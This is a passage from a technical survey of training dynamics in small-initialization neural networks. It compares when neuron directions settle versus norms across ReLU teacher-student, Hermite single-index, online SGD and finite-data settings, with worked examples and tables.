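H(t + 1) ≈ (1 − nη/2)·H(t).

In continuous time, the missing length decays like e^(−nt/2), so it shrinks ten times as fast with ten students as with one. For n = 1, this agrees with the exact solution, in which 1 − r falls like e^(−t/2). The shared push also keeps the students' components along v within a factor of two of each other in length.

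The angles may increase again during Phase 2, since the students are now large enough to change one another's directions. A bound on one student's angle would depend on all the others, so Xu and Du bound the sum of sin²(θᵢ/2) over all students. They show that every angle stays below a second tolerance ε₂, which is much looser than the first because ε₁ has to be of order ε₂⁶/√n. Phase 2 ends after about ln(1/(36ε₂))/(nη) steps, when H and all the angles are small.

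Phase 3 is local convergence. Every norm stays between 1/(4n) and 4/n, and after T further steps the loss is at most of order

n⁴/(ηT)³.

This is much slower than for a single student, where the loss falls exponentially. Xu and Du credit the proof for one student to *Learning a Single Neuron with Gradient Methods* (2020). They also prove a matching lower bound for gradient flow, so the power of 3 is the true rate for two or more students.

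### Why the last part of the turn is slow

If two students lie on opposite sides of the teacher, each at a small angle θ to it, and their weight vectors add up to v, their sideways components cancel. On any input that activates both students, their combined output is ⟨w₁ + w₂, x⟩ = ⟨v, x⟩, which is exactly the teacher's output.

The network makes errors only on inputs that activate one student but not the other. These inputs lie in a thin wedge near the boundary where the neurons switch on or off. The wedge's share of all inputs is proportional to the angle θ, and the error inside it is also proportional to θ, so the squared error there is proportional to θ². The loss is therefore proportional to θ³ and its slope to θ². As the students approach the teacher, the slope that aligns them shrinks much faster than the angle.

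Xu and Du work through a mirror-image pair of this kind. Once the missing length is gone, their equations give

dθ/dt ≈ −θ²/π and loss ≈ θ³/(6π).

If the right side of the first equation were proportional to θ, the angle would decay exponentially. Because it contains θ², the angle eventually falls like π/t, and the loss falls like 1.6/t³. (The constants are our own calculation from the gradient.)

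Suppose the two students start at 90 degrees to v, on opposite sides, each with norm 0.001. As with one student, each sideways component grows to about 0.002 during the early turn. Each student then grows to a length of one half, which leaves it at an angle of about 0.004 radian from v. The missing length falls below 1% by time 4.6, but the angle doesn't halve again until about time 790. At time 1,000 the loss is about 3 × 10^(−10). A single student with the same starting norm and angle reaches that loss by about time 21.

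The full proof replaces the mirror-image pair with the total distance between the students' sideways components,

Z = the sum of ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ over all pairs,

where zᵢ is the part of wᵢ at right angles to v. After Phase 2, Z cannot shrink faster than a constant times Z². It is therefore at least of order 1/t, and the loss is at least of order Z³. With a single student there are no pairs and Z is always zero. Its sideways component is C(π − θ)e^(−t/2), which decays exponentially.

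Some starts with several students also avoid the slowdown. If all the students begin exactly parallel to the teacher, or exactly equal to one another, Z is zero and the loss falls exponentially. A random start produces either case with probability zero. Students that start nearly equal don't avoid the slowdown for long, because gradient flow separates sideways components that point in almost the same direction.

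The 1/t³ rate also follows from a lower bound on the gradient. Under gradient flow, the loss L falls at speed ‖∇L‖², so a bound ‖∇L‖² ≥ cL would give exponential convergence. Xu and Du can prove only that, near the end of training, ‖∇L‖ is at least a constant times L^(2/3). L therefore falls at a speed of at least a constant times L^(4/3), and solving that inequality gives the 1/t³ rate. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) identifies a related failure for ReLU students that learn a linear teacher. When the student has three or more neurons, no single constant c satisfies ‖∇L‖² ≥ cL near one of the solutions.

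With several students, the early alignment is only approximate. They turn most of the way while tiny, grow to full size, and finish turning long afterwards. In the example above, direction settles before norm if the tolerance is 0.1 radian, but with a tolerance of 0.001 radian it settles at around time 2,400, hundreds of times later than the norm.

Xu and Du checked the rate in a simulation with σ = 0.1, a step size of 0.05 and a teacher of norm 1. The loss fell exponentially with one student and much more slowly with two or more. They estimated the power by dividing the logarithm of the loss by the logarithm of ηT, and this ratio moved towards −3.

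The drift is slow because, if the loss is A/(ηT)³, the ratio is −3 + log A/log(ηT), and the second term shrinks only as 1/log(ηT). With A = 100, the ratio is still −2.33 when ηT is 1,000 and −2.67 when ηT is a million.

The simulation supports the T^(−3) rate, but it is not evidence that direction settles before norm, because the plots show only the loss. In 100 dimensions, the starting norm of about σ√d would also be close to 1, which counts as standard initialization.

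### The step size has to be small too

Gradient flow describes the turn poorly when the first step of gradient descent is much longer than the neuron. For a tiny student at 90 degrees to the teacher, the gradient has a length of about 0.3, so one step moves the student by about 0.3η.

We can see the effect by repeating the earlier calculation with a step size of 0.05. The student starts at 90 degrees with a norm of 0.001. The first step adds 0.0125 along the teacher and about 0.008 along the student's starting direction, which leaves the student at 36 degrees with a norm of 0.015. Under gradient flow, it would have turned almost all the way to the teacher by the time it reached that norm, and its component along the starting direction would never have exceeded 0.002. Here that component is already 0.009. The angle falls below 0.1 radian at the sixth step, when the norm is 0.13, compared with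 0.019 under gradient flow.

The student still learns the direction before the norm in this run, but by a much smaller margin. The large step has in effect raised the starting norm to about the length of the step. With a step size of 1, a single update would take the student to a norm of 0.3 at an angle of 33 degrees, and the early stage would disappear.

The curvature of the loss leads to the same restriction. Xu and Du note that the curvature grows like 1/‖w‖ as a student's norm shrinks. At a norm of 0.001 and an angle of 90 degrees, it is about 320 in the direction of the teacher. Moving the student by 0.001 in that direction changes the gradient by about 0.22, roughly three quarters of its original length. If a step is much longer than the neuron's norm, the gradient computed at its start therefore becomes inaccurate before the step ends.

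The Phase 1 theorem therefore requires η to be at most of order ε₁²σ√d, a small fraction of the starting norm. Phase 2 has a stricter limit, of order ε₁²σ²d, so that errors from individual steps don't build up while the students grow.

Experiments do not always meet these conditions. Zhu and colleagues trained on 100-dimensional inputs with σ = 0.000001 and a step size of 0.0005, so neurons started with norms of about 0.00001. Their teachers had norm 5, which makes the gradient larger, so the first update was roughly 100 times a neuron's starting norm. They observed alignment followed by growth, but found the boundary between the two phases "not very clear". The large steps may be one reason.

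## Weak first signals: single-index targets of higher information exponent

For a ReLU student at a right angle to its teacher, the gradient points clearly towards the teacher, so a tiny neuron turns almost at once. A target with information exponent k above 1 gives a much weaker signal, because the turning speed near the start is proportional to mᵏ⁻¹ and the starting overlap m is tiny. Turning can then take nearly all of training, so the norm could grow first.

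### How overlap and norm are linked

The simplest case has one student neuron and a target with a single Hermite term. In the model of Ren and colleagues, the student computes r²hₖ(⟨w̄, x⟩), where r is its norm, and the target is a·hₖ(⟨u, x⟩). Here a > 0 is the strength of the target and no longer an output weight. To match the target, the student needs m = 1 and r² = a.

Because hₖ has an average square of 1 under Gaussian inputs, the loss is

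½a² − a·r²·mᵏ + ½r⁴.

Ren and colleagues split the gradient of the general many-neuron loss into its radial and tangential parts (their Lemma B.1). With one neuron and one Hermite term, their formulas reduce to

d(m²)/dt = 2k·a·mᵏ(1 − m²),

d(r²)/dt = 4r²(a·mᵏ − r²).

The norm does not appear in the first equation, because the homogeneity degree is 2 and a single student's own output cannot turn it.

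The earlier formula for the norm's growth during the turn left out the student's own output. To include it, we can rewrite both equations with logarithms:

d log(1 − m²)/dt = −2k·a·mᵏ,

d log(rᵏ)/dt = 2k·a·mᵏ − 2k·r².

When we add them, the target's contribution cancels and only the student's own output is left:

d log[(1 − m²)·rᵏ]/dt = −2k·r².

While the student's output has a negligible effect, the right side is close to zero, and we recover the earlier formula in a simpler form:

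(1 − m²)·rᵏ = constant.

The norm can therefore grow a lot only if the neuron is almost perfectly aligned, with 1 − m² very small. Later, when the student's output is no longer negligible, the quantity on the left falls, so the norm at any given overlap is smaller than the relation predicts. The overlap still follows the same path, so the student's output only delays the norm's growth.

### A plateau and a sudden rise

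For k = 4, write q for the squared overlap m². The first equation becomes

dq/dt = 8a·q²(1 − q).

While q is small, we can ignore the factor 1 − q, and the solution is

q(t) = 1/(1/q(0) − 8at).

The denominator decreases linearly and reaches zero at time 1/(8a·q(0)). The first doubling of q takes half of this time, the second a quarter and the third an eighth. The overlap therefore changes little for most of the search and then rises sharply.

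With the factor 1 − q included, the solution gives the time at which the squared overlap reaches any value q:

8at = 1/q(0) − 1/q + log[q/(1 − q)] − log[q(0)/(1 − q(0))].

For a = 1, d = 1,000, a starting squared norm of 10⁻⁶ and a starting squared overlap of 1/d, the search should last about 1,000/8 = 125 time units.

| Time | Squared overlap | Squared norm | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.0000010 | 0.5000 |
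| 62.6 | 0.002 | 0.0000010 | 0.5000 |
| 112.8 | 0.01 | 0.0000010 | 0.5000 |
| 124.3 | 0.1 | 0.0000011 | 0.5000 |
| 125.6 | 0.5 | 0.0000014 | 0.5000 |
| 126.3 | 0.99 | 0.000010 | 0.49999 |
| 129.2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 130.3 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.00005 |

The squared norm has grown by a factor of only 1.4 when the squared overlap reaches ½, and by a factor of 10 when the squared overlap reaches 0.99. It therefore starts to grow slightly before the turn is complete, but at 10⁻⁵ it is still negligible. By the time the squared norm reaches ½, the squared overlap is within about 10⁻¹² of 1.

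With the thresholds from the first section (an overlap of 0.99 and half the target norm), the turning time is 126.2 and the growing time is 128.9. Direction settles first, since the norm is below 0.003 at the turning time. But the gap is only 2% of the total time, so the two curves would seem to rise together on a plot of the whole run.

### Growth after alignment, and the drop in the loss

Once the neuron is aligned, mᵏ is close to 1 and the norm equation simplifies to

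d(r²)/dt ≈ 4r²(a − r²).

This is logistic growth: exponential at first, then slower as r² approaches a. Lemma C.7 of Ren and colleagues proves this equation with an explicit error term. The error covers the remaining misalignment and, in larger networks, the influence of other neurons and target directions. If r₁ is the norm when this stage begins, the solution without the error is

r²(t) = a/[1 + (a/r₁² − 1)e^(−4at)],

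where t counts from the start of the stage. Going from a squared norm of 10⁻⁶ to ½ takes log(10⁶)/4, or about 3.5 time units, when a = 1. Part of this growth happens while the overlap is completing its rise.

Their next lemma bounds the time needed to bring r² within ε of a, starting from norm r₀, by

3·log(a²/(r₀²ε))/a.

The logistic solution gives about a twelfth of that. With ε = 0.01 in our example, the bound is 55 time units and the actual time is about 4.6. The looser bound is enough for their theorem because the search time grows as a power of the dimension, while the time bounded here grows only logarithmically.

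The loss stays flat because a tiny neuron cannot reduce it much, whatever its direction. The lowest possible loss at a given norm is ½(a − r²)², which requires perfect alignment. With a = 1 and r² = 10⁻⁶, this is 0.499999. After alignment, the loss is almost exactly this minimum, so it falls only as the norm grows. In the example, it falls from 99% to 1% of its starting value between times 127.9 and 129.7.

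When an algorithm keeps the student at length 1, the loss depends only on the overlap, so it drops suddenly when the neuron turns. With a free norm and a small start, the drop comes later, as the neuron grows after turning. If we reduce the starting squared norm to 10⁻²⁰, the overlap curve does not change, but the loss stays flat for about 8 more time units.

### How long the search takes

The same calculation works for every k above 2. Near the start, dm/dt = k·a·mᵏ⁻¹, so 1/mᵏ⁻² falls at the steady rate k(k − 2)a. Starting from an overlap m₀, the search therefore lasts about

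1/[k(k − 2)·a·m₀ᵏ⁻²].

For a typical overlap of 1/√d, this gives a time proportional to d^(k/2 − 1). For k = 2, the overlap grows exponentially and the search takes about log(d)/(4a). The table uses a = 1, and its last column comes from the relation between overlap and norm.

| k | Search time, d = 1,000 | Search time, d = 1,000,000 | Growth of the norm by overlap 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 7.1-fold |
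| 3 | 11 | 330 | 3.7-fold |
| 4 | 125 | 125,000 | 2.7-fold |
| 6 | 42,000 | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 1.9-fold |

A higher exponent makes the search far longer but lets the norm grow less during the turn.

Şimşek and colleagues prove the same scaling for gradient flow, with matching upper and lower bounds of order d^(k/2 − 1) for k ≥ 3 and log d for k = 2. Their result also covers targets with several directions, as long as no two are more than 90 degrees apart and the starting overlaps are all positive. They fix every neuron's norm at 1, which doesn't affect the search time here because the norm drops out of the overlap equation.

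The search time also depends heavily on the random initial overlap m₀. For k = 4 it is proportional to 1/m₀², and √d·m₀ is roughly standard normal. In the example with d = 1,000, the median search takes about 275 time units. About one start in twenty has more than twice the typical overlap, and the search then takes less than 31 units, while about one in twelve has less than a tenth of the typical overlap, and the search takes more than 12,500.

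The sign of the starting overlap matters when k is odd. A negative overlap rises towards zero and stalls there, and the norm shrinks because a·mᵏ is negative. Half of all random starts fail this way. Ren and colleagues avoid the problem by using even activations, for which u and −u are equally good.

### Why k = 2 is different

For k = 2, the relation between overlap and norm becomes (1 − m²)·r² = constant. The left side is the squared length of the neuron's component perpendicular to the target, so this component stays fixed while the component along the target grows.

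We can also see this from the small-weight equation, which is now linear:

dw/dt = 2a⟨w, u⟩u.

The component along u grows like e^(2at), while the rest of the vector stays fixed. This is a continuous version of power iteration, a standard method that finds a matrix's leading eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix. The search ends when the growing component overtakes the fixed one. The norm then grows at the same exponential rate until it nears its target.

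With a = 1, d = 1,000 and a starting norm r₀ = 0.001, the component along the target starts at about 0.00003 and the sideways component at 0.001. The two are equal at time 1.7. The overlap reaches 0.99 at time 2.7, when the norm is 0.007, and the norm reaches half its target at time 4.9. Search and growth take comparable times here, about log(d)/4 and log(1/r₀)/2, and neither is negligible unless r₀ or d is extreme.

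The result therefore depends on how the starting norm scales with the dimension. If r₀ = 1/d, the ratio of turning time to growing time approaches one third as d grows, whereas for k = 4 it approaches 1.

### When the norm gets ahead

For k = 2 and a = 1, the direction settles first if the starting norm is below about 0.08. Above that, the norm reaches half its target before the overlap reaches 0.99. In 1,000 dimensions, a norm that starts at 1 falls to 0.43 and has risen back to 0.91 when the overlap reaches 0.99.

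The dip comes from the student's own output. A badly aligned student of ordinary size adds error to the prediction, so the gradient shortens it. For k = 4 the search is long enough for this effect to remove almost the whole norm. While the overlap is tiny, the norm equation is close to d(r²)/dt = −4r⁴, which gives

r²(t) = 1/(1/r₀² + 4t).

A student that starts with norm 1 shrinks to about 0.045 before its overlap starts to rise quickly. When the overlap reaches 0.99, the norm has recovered only to about 0.12. So even from a standard initialization, the norm makes its final rise after the student has turned toward the target, at least for a single neuron under gradient flow on the population loss.

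A constant term in the activation can reverse the order. The Hermite polynomials h₂ and h₄ average to zero under Gaussian inputs, but many common functions do not. If the student and target both have a non-zero average, their outputs agree to some extent whatever the student's direction, so the norm can grow without any alignment.

The plain square z² = 1 + √2·h₂(z) is the simplest example. Suppose that the student computes ⟨w, x⟩² and the target is ⟨u, x⟩². The neural correlation function is then r²(1 + 2m²), and the small-weight equation is

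dw/dt = 2w + 4⟨w, u⟩u.

Now the sideways component grows too, like e^(2t), while the component along u grows like e^(6t). In 1,000 dimensions the overlap reaches 0.99 at time 1.35 from any starting norm. The norm may or may not be behind it:

| Starting norm | Time when the norm is 0.5 | Overlap at that time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 1.25 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 1.63 | 0.999 |

The direction settles before the norm only if the starting norm is below about 0.005. This limit falls as the dimension rises, because the norm grows by a factor of order d^(1/4) during the search. With h₂, the limit stays near 0.08 in any high dimension. These figures include the student's own output.

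The effect is much stronger at higher exponents because the search lasts much longer. Suppose both activations are (h₀ + h₄)/√2, with the other numbers as in the k = 4 example. The search now takes about 250 time units, but the norm reaches half its target after only 6.6. It then levels off at about 0.71, while the student's direction is still essentially random. At that norm, the student's average output is half the target's. Further growth would bring the averages closer, but the misaligned h₄ part would add more error than the closer averages would remove. Subtracting the average from the training labels removes this early growth. The usual claim that direction comes first for high exponents therefore assumes that the target has no constant term, or that something else has already fitted it.

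### Online SGD: drift against noise

Gradient flow on the population loss has no sampling noise. Online SGD estimates the gradient from one fresh example per step, and during the search the noise in that estimate is far larger than the signal.

Ben Arous and colleagues describe the change in overlap at each step as the sum of a drift and a random error. With step size δ/d, it is roughly

(δ/d)·(c·mᵏ⁻¹ + noise),

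where c is a constant and the noise has average zero and size of order 1. For k = 4 and d = 1,000, the drift at the start is about 30,000 times smaller than the noise in a single step. But drift always pushes the same way, so after T steps it has added up in proportion to T. Independent errors partly cancel, and their sum grows only like √T.

This explains how many examples the algorithm needs. On the drift alone, the search takes about d^(k/2)/δ steps for k above 2. The accumulated noise, about δ√T/d, must stay below the starting overlap of 1/√d, or it will swamp the signal. This requires δ to be at most about √(d/T). Putting this largest step size into the search time gives

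T ≈ d^(k/2)·√(T/d), and so T ≈ dᵏ⁻¹.

Each step uses one example, so the number of steps is also the number of examples. Ben Arous and colleagues prove that for k of 3 or more, order dᵏ⁻¹ examples suffice, up to logarithmic factors, and that with substantially fewer examples, the overlap stays near zero. The lower bound assumes that the step size is not too large for the length of the run. The threshold is of order d for k = 1 and d·log d for k = 2, up to logarithmic factors in the upper bound. In 1,000 dimensions, dᵏ⁻¹ is a million for k = 3 and a billion for k = 4.

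Once the overlap reaches any fixed positive value, the rest of the turn needs only order d examples, whatever the information exponent k. When k is at least 2, the share of the data used in the search therefore approaches 100% as the dimension d grows.

In their simulations in 3,000 dimensions, runs from random starts used 300,000 examples for the target z² and 90 million for z³ − 3z, and most of the data went into the search in both cases. The path of the overlap varied noticeably from run to run. When the overlap started at 0.5, the runs stayed close to the noise-free curve, and 1.5 million examples were more than enough for either target.

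Because the algorithm fixes the student's norm, these results give the length of the search but not the order.

Ren and colleagues do not constrain the norm in their analysis of online SGD, and the noise in the direction stays bounded however small the neuron is. A random sideways step of a given size turns a short vector more than a long one, but in their model the gradient from a single example is proportional to the norm, so the two effects cancel. If the output weight were fixed, as in the ReLU example, the gradient would not shrink with the norm and the noise in the direction would grow like 1/r.

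With enough small steps, the noisy overlap therefore stays close to the gradient-flow solution. Ren and colleagues prove that the norm starts to grow appreciably only after the direction is nearly exact, and then converges quickly. The number of examples again scales as dᵏ⁻¹. Their theorem covers activations that are even functions with k ≥ 4, and allows many orthogonal target directions at once.

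### Shortening the search

The dᵏ⁻¹ sample requirement applies to plain online SGD with small steps, and later algorithms need fewer examples. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2025) reviews the main improvements. A smoothed version of online SGD needs only about d^(k/2) examples for k of 2 or more. Taking two steps on each example can reduce the number further, because it then depends on the generative exponent, which can be much lower than k.

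The second step helps because the first has already moved the weights by an amount that depends on the label y. The gradient at the new position therefore contains powers of y, such as y², as well as y itself. For the target h₃, squaring the labels lowers the information exponent from 3 to 2, which reduces the number of examples needed from about d² to d, up to logarithmic factors.

Tsiolis and colleagues show that this works only if the first of the two steps is large enough. With a small first step, the terms in y² are too weak to matter and the complexity returns to dᵏ⁻¹. They obtain a similar gain without reusing examples by updating the output weights first, at a larger learning rate. Large steps can therefore shorten the search in a way gradient flow does not capture. Their analysis also keeps the hidden weights at length 1, so it gives no evidence about whether direction or norm settles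 first.

For k = 2, reusing the whole data set at every step could at best reduce the number of examples needed from order d·log d to order d. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (Kovačević, Ji and colleagues, 2026) shows that it does not do so with the plain square activation, a correlation loss and a fixed norm. Training then amounts to power iteration on the sum of y·xxᵀ over all n examples. The target direction contributes an eigenvalue of order n. But the largest label among n examples is about 2·log n and the squared length of an input is about d, so a single example can contribute an eigenvalue of order d·log n. If n is too small, the neuron aligns with unusual examples instead of the target.

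Truncating the activation to keep labels from becoming very large removes this problem, and order d examples are then enough. Kovačević and colleagues also prove a version with the square loss, small initialization and an unconstrained norm, in which full-batch gradient descent recovers the target vector's direction and length exactly after order log d steps. The logarithm matches the search time for k = 2. However, the truncated square still has a non-zero average, so a neuron can grow before it turns, and we cannot infer from exact recovery at the end which happened first.

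## Finite data sets: which directions the neurons find

With an unlimited supply of Gaussian inputs, the target's directions are the only special ones. A fixed training set of n examples lacks this symmetry because some regions hold many inputs and others none. The direction a small neuron finds therefore depends on where the inputs lie as well as on the target.

### The vector that steers a small neuron

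While the network's output is negligible, the vector D from the two-layer equations depends only on the data and on which inputs activate the neuron:

D(w) = (1/n) × the sum of yₖxₖ over all inputs xₖ with ⟨w, xₖ⟩ > 0.

The hidden weights move with velocity a·D(w), where a is the output weight. We can call a neuron positive or negative according to the sign of a. A positive neuron gains length along D(w) while its component perpendicular to D(w) stays fixed, so it turns towards D(w). A negative neuron turns away from it. In a balanced positive neuron, the angle θ to D(w) obeys

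dθ/dt = −‖D(w)‖ sin θ.

D(w) depends on w only through the neuron's activation pattern, the list of inputs on which it is active. All weight vectors with the same pattern form a cone, and D is constant inside it. When the neuron crosses into the next cone, it becomes active or inactive on some input xₖ, D jumps by yₖxₖ/n, and the neuron turns toward the new D. It can settle only if the D for its current cone lies in that cone.

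Boursier and Flammarion call a non-zero D(w) an extremal vector if D(w) or −D(w) has the same activation pattern as w. Up to scaling, these vectors are the critical points on the unit sphere of

G(w) = ⟨w, D(w)⟩,

which is the neural correlation function of a neuron whose output weight is 1. Positive neurons climb G and negative neurons descend it.

One example has the inputs (−0.9, 1), (0, 1) and (0.9, 1), with target values 1, 0.1 and 1. The second coordinate acts as a bias. Angles in the table are measured from the first axis.

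| Direction of the neuron | Active inputs | Direction of D(w) |
|---|---|---|
| −42° to 0° | third | 48° |
| 0° to 42° | second and third | 51° |
| 42° to 138° | all three | 90° |
| 138° to 180° | first and second | 129° |
| 180° to 222° | first | 132° |
| 222° to 318° | none | D(w) = 0 |

A positive neuron that starts at −27° turns toward 48°. At 0° it becomes active on the second input and turns toward 51°, and at 42° it becomes active on the first input and turns toward 90°. It stops at 90° because that is the only entry in the last column that lies within its own row's range. This data set therefore has one extremal vector. Negative neurons turn the other way until they are inactive on all three inputs, and then they stop moving.

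### Orthogonal inputs

The analysis is simplest when the inputs are orthogonal, which requires n ≤ d. *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* (Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2022) works out the whole course of training for orthogonal inputs of length 1.

Moving a neuron along one input does not change its inner product with any other, so training on one input cannot activate the neuron on another. A positive neuron stays active on the positively labelled inputs where it starts active, becomes inactive on the negatively labelled ones, and never becomes active on new inputs. Its activation pattern at random initialization therefore determines its final direction. With n₊ positively labelled inputs, positive neurons alone have 2^(n₊) − 1 possible directions.

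Boursier and colleagues follow the positive neurons that start active on every positively labelled input. These turn towards D₊, the sum of yₖxₖ/n over those inputs. The corresponding negative neurons turn towards −D₋, where D₋ is the same sum over the negatively labelled inputs. We can assume that D₊ is the longer of the two and write κ = ‖D₊‖/‖D₋‖. The starting weights are balanced, and each hidden weight vector is λ times a standard Gaussian vector. At time

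t₁ = ε·log(1/λ)/‖D₋‖,

each of these neurons has an overlap of at least 1 − 2λ^ε with its direction, and no neuron's norm has grown beyond 2λ^(−κε) times the largest starting norm. Here ε is a small constant from the proof.

The table uses λ = 10⁻⁴ and κ = 1.2. We calculated the fourth column ourselves. These neurons start less than 90 degrees from their direction, and solving the small-weight equations from there gives an overlap of at least (1 − λ^(2ε))/(1 + λ^(2ε)).

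| ε | t₁ × ‖D₋‖ | Overlap guaranteed by the lemma | Overlap from the small-weight equations | Limit on growth of the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.46 | −0.26 | 0.43 | 3.5-fold |
| 0.25 | 2.3 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 32-fold |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 0.98 | 0.9998 | 500-fold |

The lemma's bound on the overlap is loose because the actual misalignment shrinks like λ^(2ε) rather than λ^ε. With ε = 0.05 the bound is useless at this scale, and guaranteeing an overlap of 0.99 would require λ of about 10⁻⁴⁶. The bound on the norm is much tighter, since a neuron aligned with D₊ from the start would grow by λ^(−κε), half of the lemma's bound. In 100 dimensions, a 32-fold increase takes the norms from about 0.001 to about 0.03, so the neurons are still small when they have turned. The theorem requires λ below roughly e^(−Cn)/√m for some constant C, where m is the number of neurons, so a scale of 10⁻⁴ would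 be small enough only for very small data sets.

The neurons aligned with D₊ then grow together. The sum u of their squared norms follows

du/dt ≈ 2‖D₊‖·u·(1 − u/(n‖D₊‖)),

the same kind of logistic growth as for a single neuron with a Hermite target. It takes a time of about log(1/λ)/‖D₊‖, or 9.2/‖D₊‖ for λ = 10⁻⁴. As the group grows, the errors on all the positively labelled inputs shrink in the same proportion, so D₊ gets shorter without turning and the neurons keep their direction.

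The negative group grows later, at a time of about log(1/λ)/‖D₋‖. Boursier and colleagues tested this with 60 neurons and two inputs, chosen so that ‖D₊‖ is twice ‖D₋‖. The second group should therefore take about twice as long as the first. The loss left its first plateau after about 5,000 steps and its second after about 11,000.

The theorem requires at least one neuron of each kind, but with 20 positively labelled inputs, only about one positive neuron in a million starts active on all of them. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (Town, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) studies much narrower networks in the limit of vanishing initialization. These networks can fit the data if each input activates at least one neuron whose sign matches its label. A random neuron does this for a given input with probability ¼. With 1,000 inputs and 40 neurons, the chance that some input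 has no such neuron is therefore at most 1,000 × (¾)⁴⁰, or about 1%.

In these networks, a typical positive neuron starts active on only half of the positively labelled inputs. If the labels are all equal, the direction it finds has an overlap of 0.71 with D₊. This direction may change again before the neuron grows. When another neuron grows and fits some of the same inputs, those inputs drop out of the sum that steers the neurons that are still small, so the small neurons turn. A neuron's direction when it grows therefore depends on which inputs it started active on and which remain unfitted. Even so, Town and colleagues prove that, for labels of bounded size, the squared norm of all the weights usually ends within a constant factor of the smallest that fits the data.

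### Two classes, well separated or close together

In classification the labels are +1 and −1. Min, Mallada and Vidal (2024), in *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization*, assume that the inner product of any two inputs is positive if their labels match and negative if they differ. Let μ > 0 be the smallest absolute value of the cosine between any two inputs.

Under this assumption, every term in ⟨yₖxₖ, D(w)⟩ is positive. At the boundary where an input labelled +1 switches on or off, a positive neuron can therefore only switch it on. At the boundary of an input labelled −1, it can only switch it off. Each input changes state at most once, so the neuron changes its pattern at most n times. With q active inputs, the next change comes within a time of order 1/(q√μ). Adding these times gives a sum of the form 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which is how a logarithm enters the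 bound on the total time:

alignment time = O(log n/√μ).

By then, every positive neuron is either active on exactly the inputs labelled +1 or inactive on all inputs. A positive neuron reaches the first outcome if it starts active on at least one input labelled +1, and at least half of all random positive neurons do. With orthogonal inputs, a neuron had to start active on every input labelled +1 to reach D₊.

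The neurons must finish turning while the small-weight equations still hold, so the proof by Min and colleagues requires a starting scale of order n^(−n/√μ)/√h, where n is the number of inputs and h the number of neurons. For 100 inputs and μ = 0.25, the first factor is 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. As with the one-neuron theorem of Xu and Du, the proof needs this condition, but it is not a guide to choosing the scale in practice.

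Their experiment used a standard deviation of 10⁻⁶. They trained 50 neurons to tell handwritten zeros from ones, after subtracting the average image so that the data roughly satisfied the assumption. The neurons aligned with the sum of their own class's images within about 2,000 steps, and the norm started to grow after about 3,000. Under the logistic loss the norm can grow forever, so we can compare the time of alignment only with the start of growth. The alignment later weakened as the loss fell, perhaps because some pairs of images violate the assumption. When they trained only the first layer, the two phases did not appear. This is consistent with a homogeneity degree of 1, which gives no long plateau.

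If the classes are close together, the early direction can be poor. Wang and Ma, in *Understanding Multi-phase Optimization Dynamics and Rich Nonlinear Behaviors of ReLU Networks*, study a data set with only two distinct inputs, x₊ and x₋, with opposite labels and a small angle between them. In their main example, the angle is 12 degrees and x₊ appears four times as often as x₋. For a neuron active on both inputs, D(w) is proportional to 4x₊ − x₋, which is about 4 degrees from x₊ and 16 degrees from x₋. The positive neurons align with this direction while their norms are still small.

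A neuron in that direction responds to both inputs, so the network labels everything positive and its accuracy stays at 80% for a long time. The accuracy then rises to 100% while every neuron that is still active keeps its activation pattern. The positive neurons become inactive on x₋ only after that, which puts them at least 90 degrees away from it. They therefore rotate at least 74 degrees after the early alignment. In the experiment, the neurons had gathered by time 200 but became inactive on x₋ only after about time 50,000, when their norms were no longer small.

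### A known teacher, but an unsymmetrical data set

No teacher neuron generates the labels in these examples, so there is no true direction to compare with the early one. In *Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network* (2023), Chistikov, Englert and Lazić analyse a finite data set labelled by a single ReLU neuron v of norm 1. They assume that every input lies within 45 degrees of v, so all the labels are positive and any two inputs are less than 90 degrees apart.

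Each positive neuron that starts active on at least one input gains the others one by one. Once it is active on all of them, it heads for

γ = (1/n) × the sum of yₖxₖ over all inputs.

By time ε·log(1/λ)/‖γ‖, a positive neuron's overlap with γ is at least 1 − λ^ε, and its norm has grown by a factor of at most 2λ^(−ε). Negative neurons become inactive on the inputs one by one and then stop moving.

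Since yₖ = ⟨v, xₖ⟩ for every input here, γ = Cv, where v is the teacher and C is the average of the matrices xₖxₖᵀ. C stretches v most in the directions in which the inputs are largest, so γ points along v only if v is an eigenvector of C, as it is when the inputs are equally spread in every direction. Chistikov and colleagues exclude this case by assumption, so in their theorem the neurons never settle on the teacher's direction while they are small.

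The aligned neurons turn toward v later, as they grow. Because they are active on every input, together they act like one linear neuron. If V is the sum of their vectors aⱼwⱼ, the vector that steers them is C(v − V). V approaches v fastest along the eigenvector of C with the largest eigenvalue and more slowly along the others, which turns the whole group. Chistikov and colleagues prove that the cosine between any two neurons in the group stays above 1 − 4λ^ε as they turn, and that the loss falls to zero exponentially. In the limit of small λ, every neuron that still contributes ends up pointing along v.

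We can compare the times in a small example. Take the inputs (1, 0.3) and (1, −0.3) and the teacher v = (0.9, 0.436), which lies 26 degrees from the first axis. C has eigenvalues 1 and 0.09, so γ = (0.9, 0.039), only 2.5 degrees from the first axis. Suppose that a balanced student starts along γ with norm 0.0001. Integrating its equations approximately gives these values:

| Time | Norm | Angle to the teacher | Overlap with the teacher |
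|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 23° | 0.92 |
| 10 | about 0.62 | 23° | 0.92 |
| 22 | about 0.97 | 8° | 0.99 |

The direction settles before the norm when measured against γ, but well after it when measured against the teacher. A smaller starting norm would not change this, because it only delays the norm's growth, and the direction turns a second time after that growth.

### General data, and a network that gets stuck

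Boursier and Flammarion's theorem does not need inputs that are orthogonal or grouped by label. It covers square and logistic loss and almost any data drawn from a continuous distribution. Each output weight must start at least as large as its hidden weight vector, and G must have no saddle points. Let Dₘₐₓ be the length of the longest vector D(w), and let ε be any constant between 0 and ⅓. If λ is below a threshold set by the data, then at time

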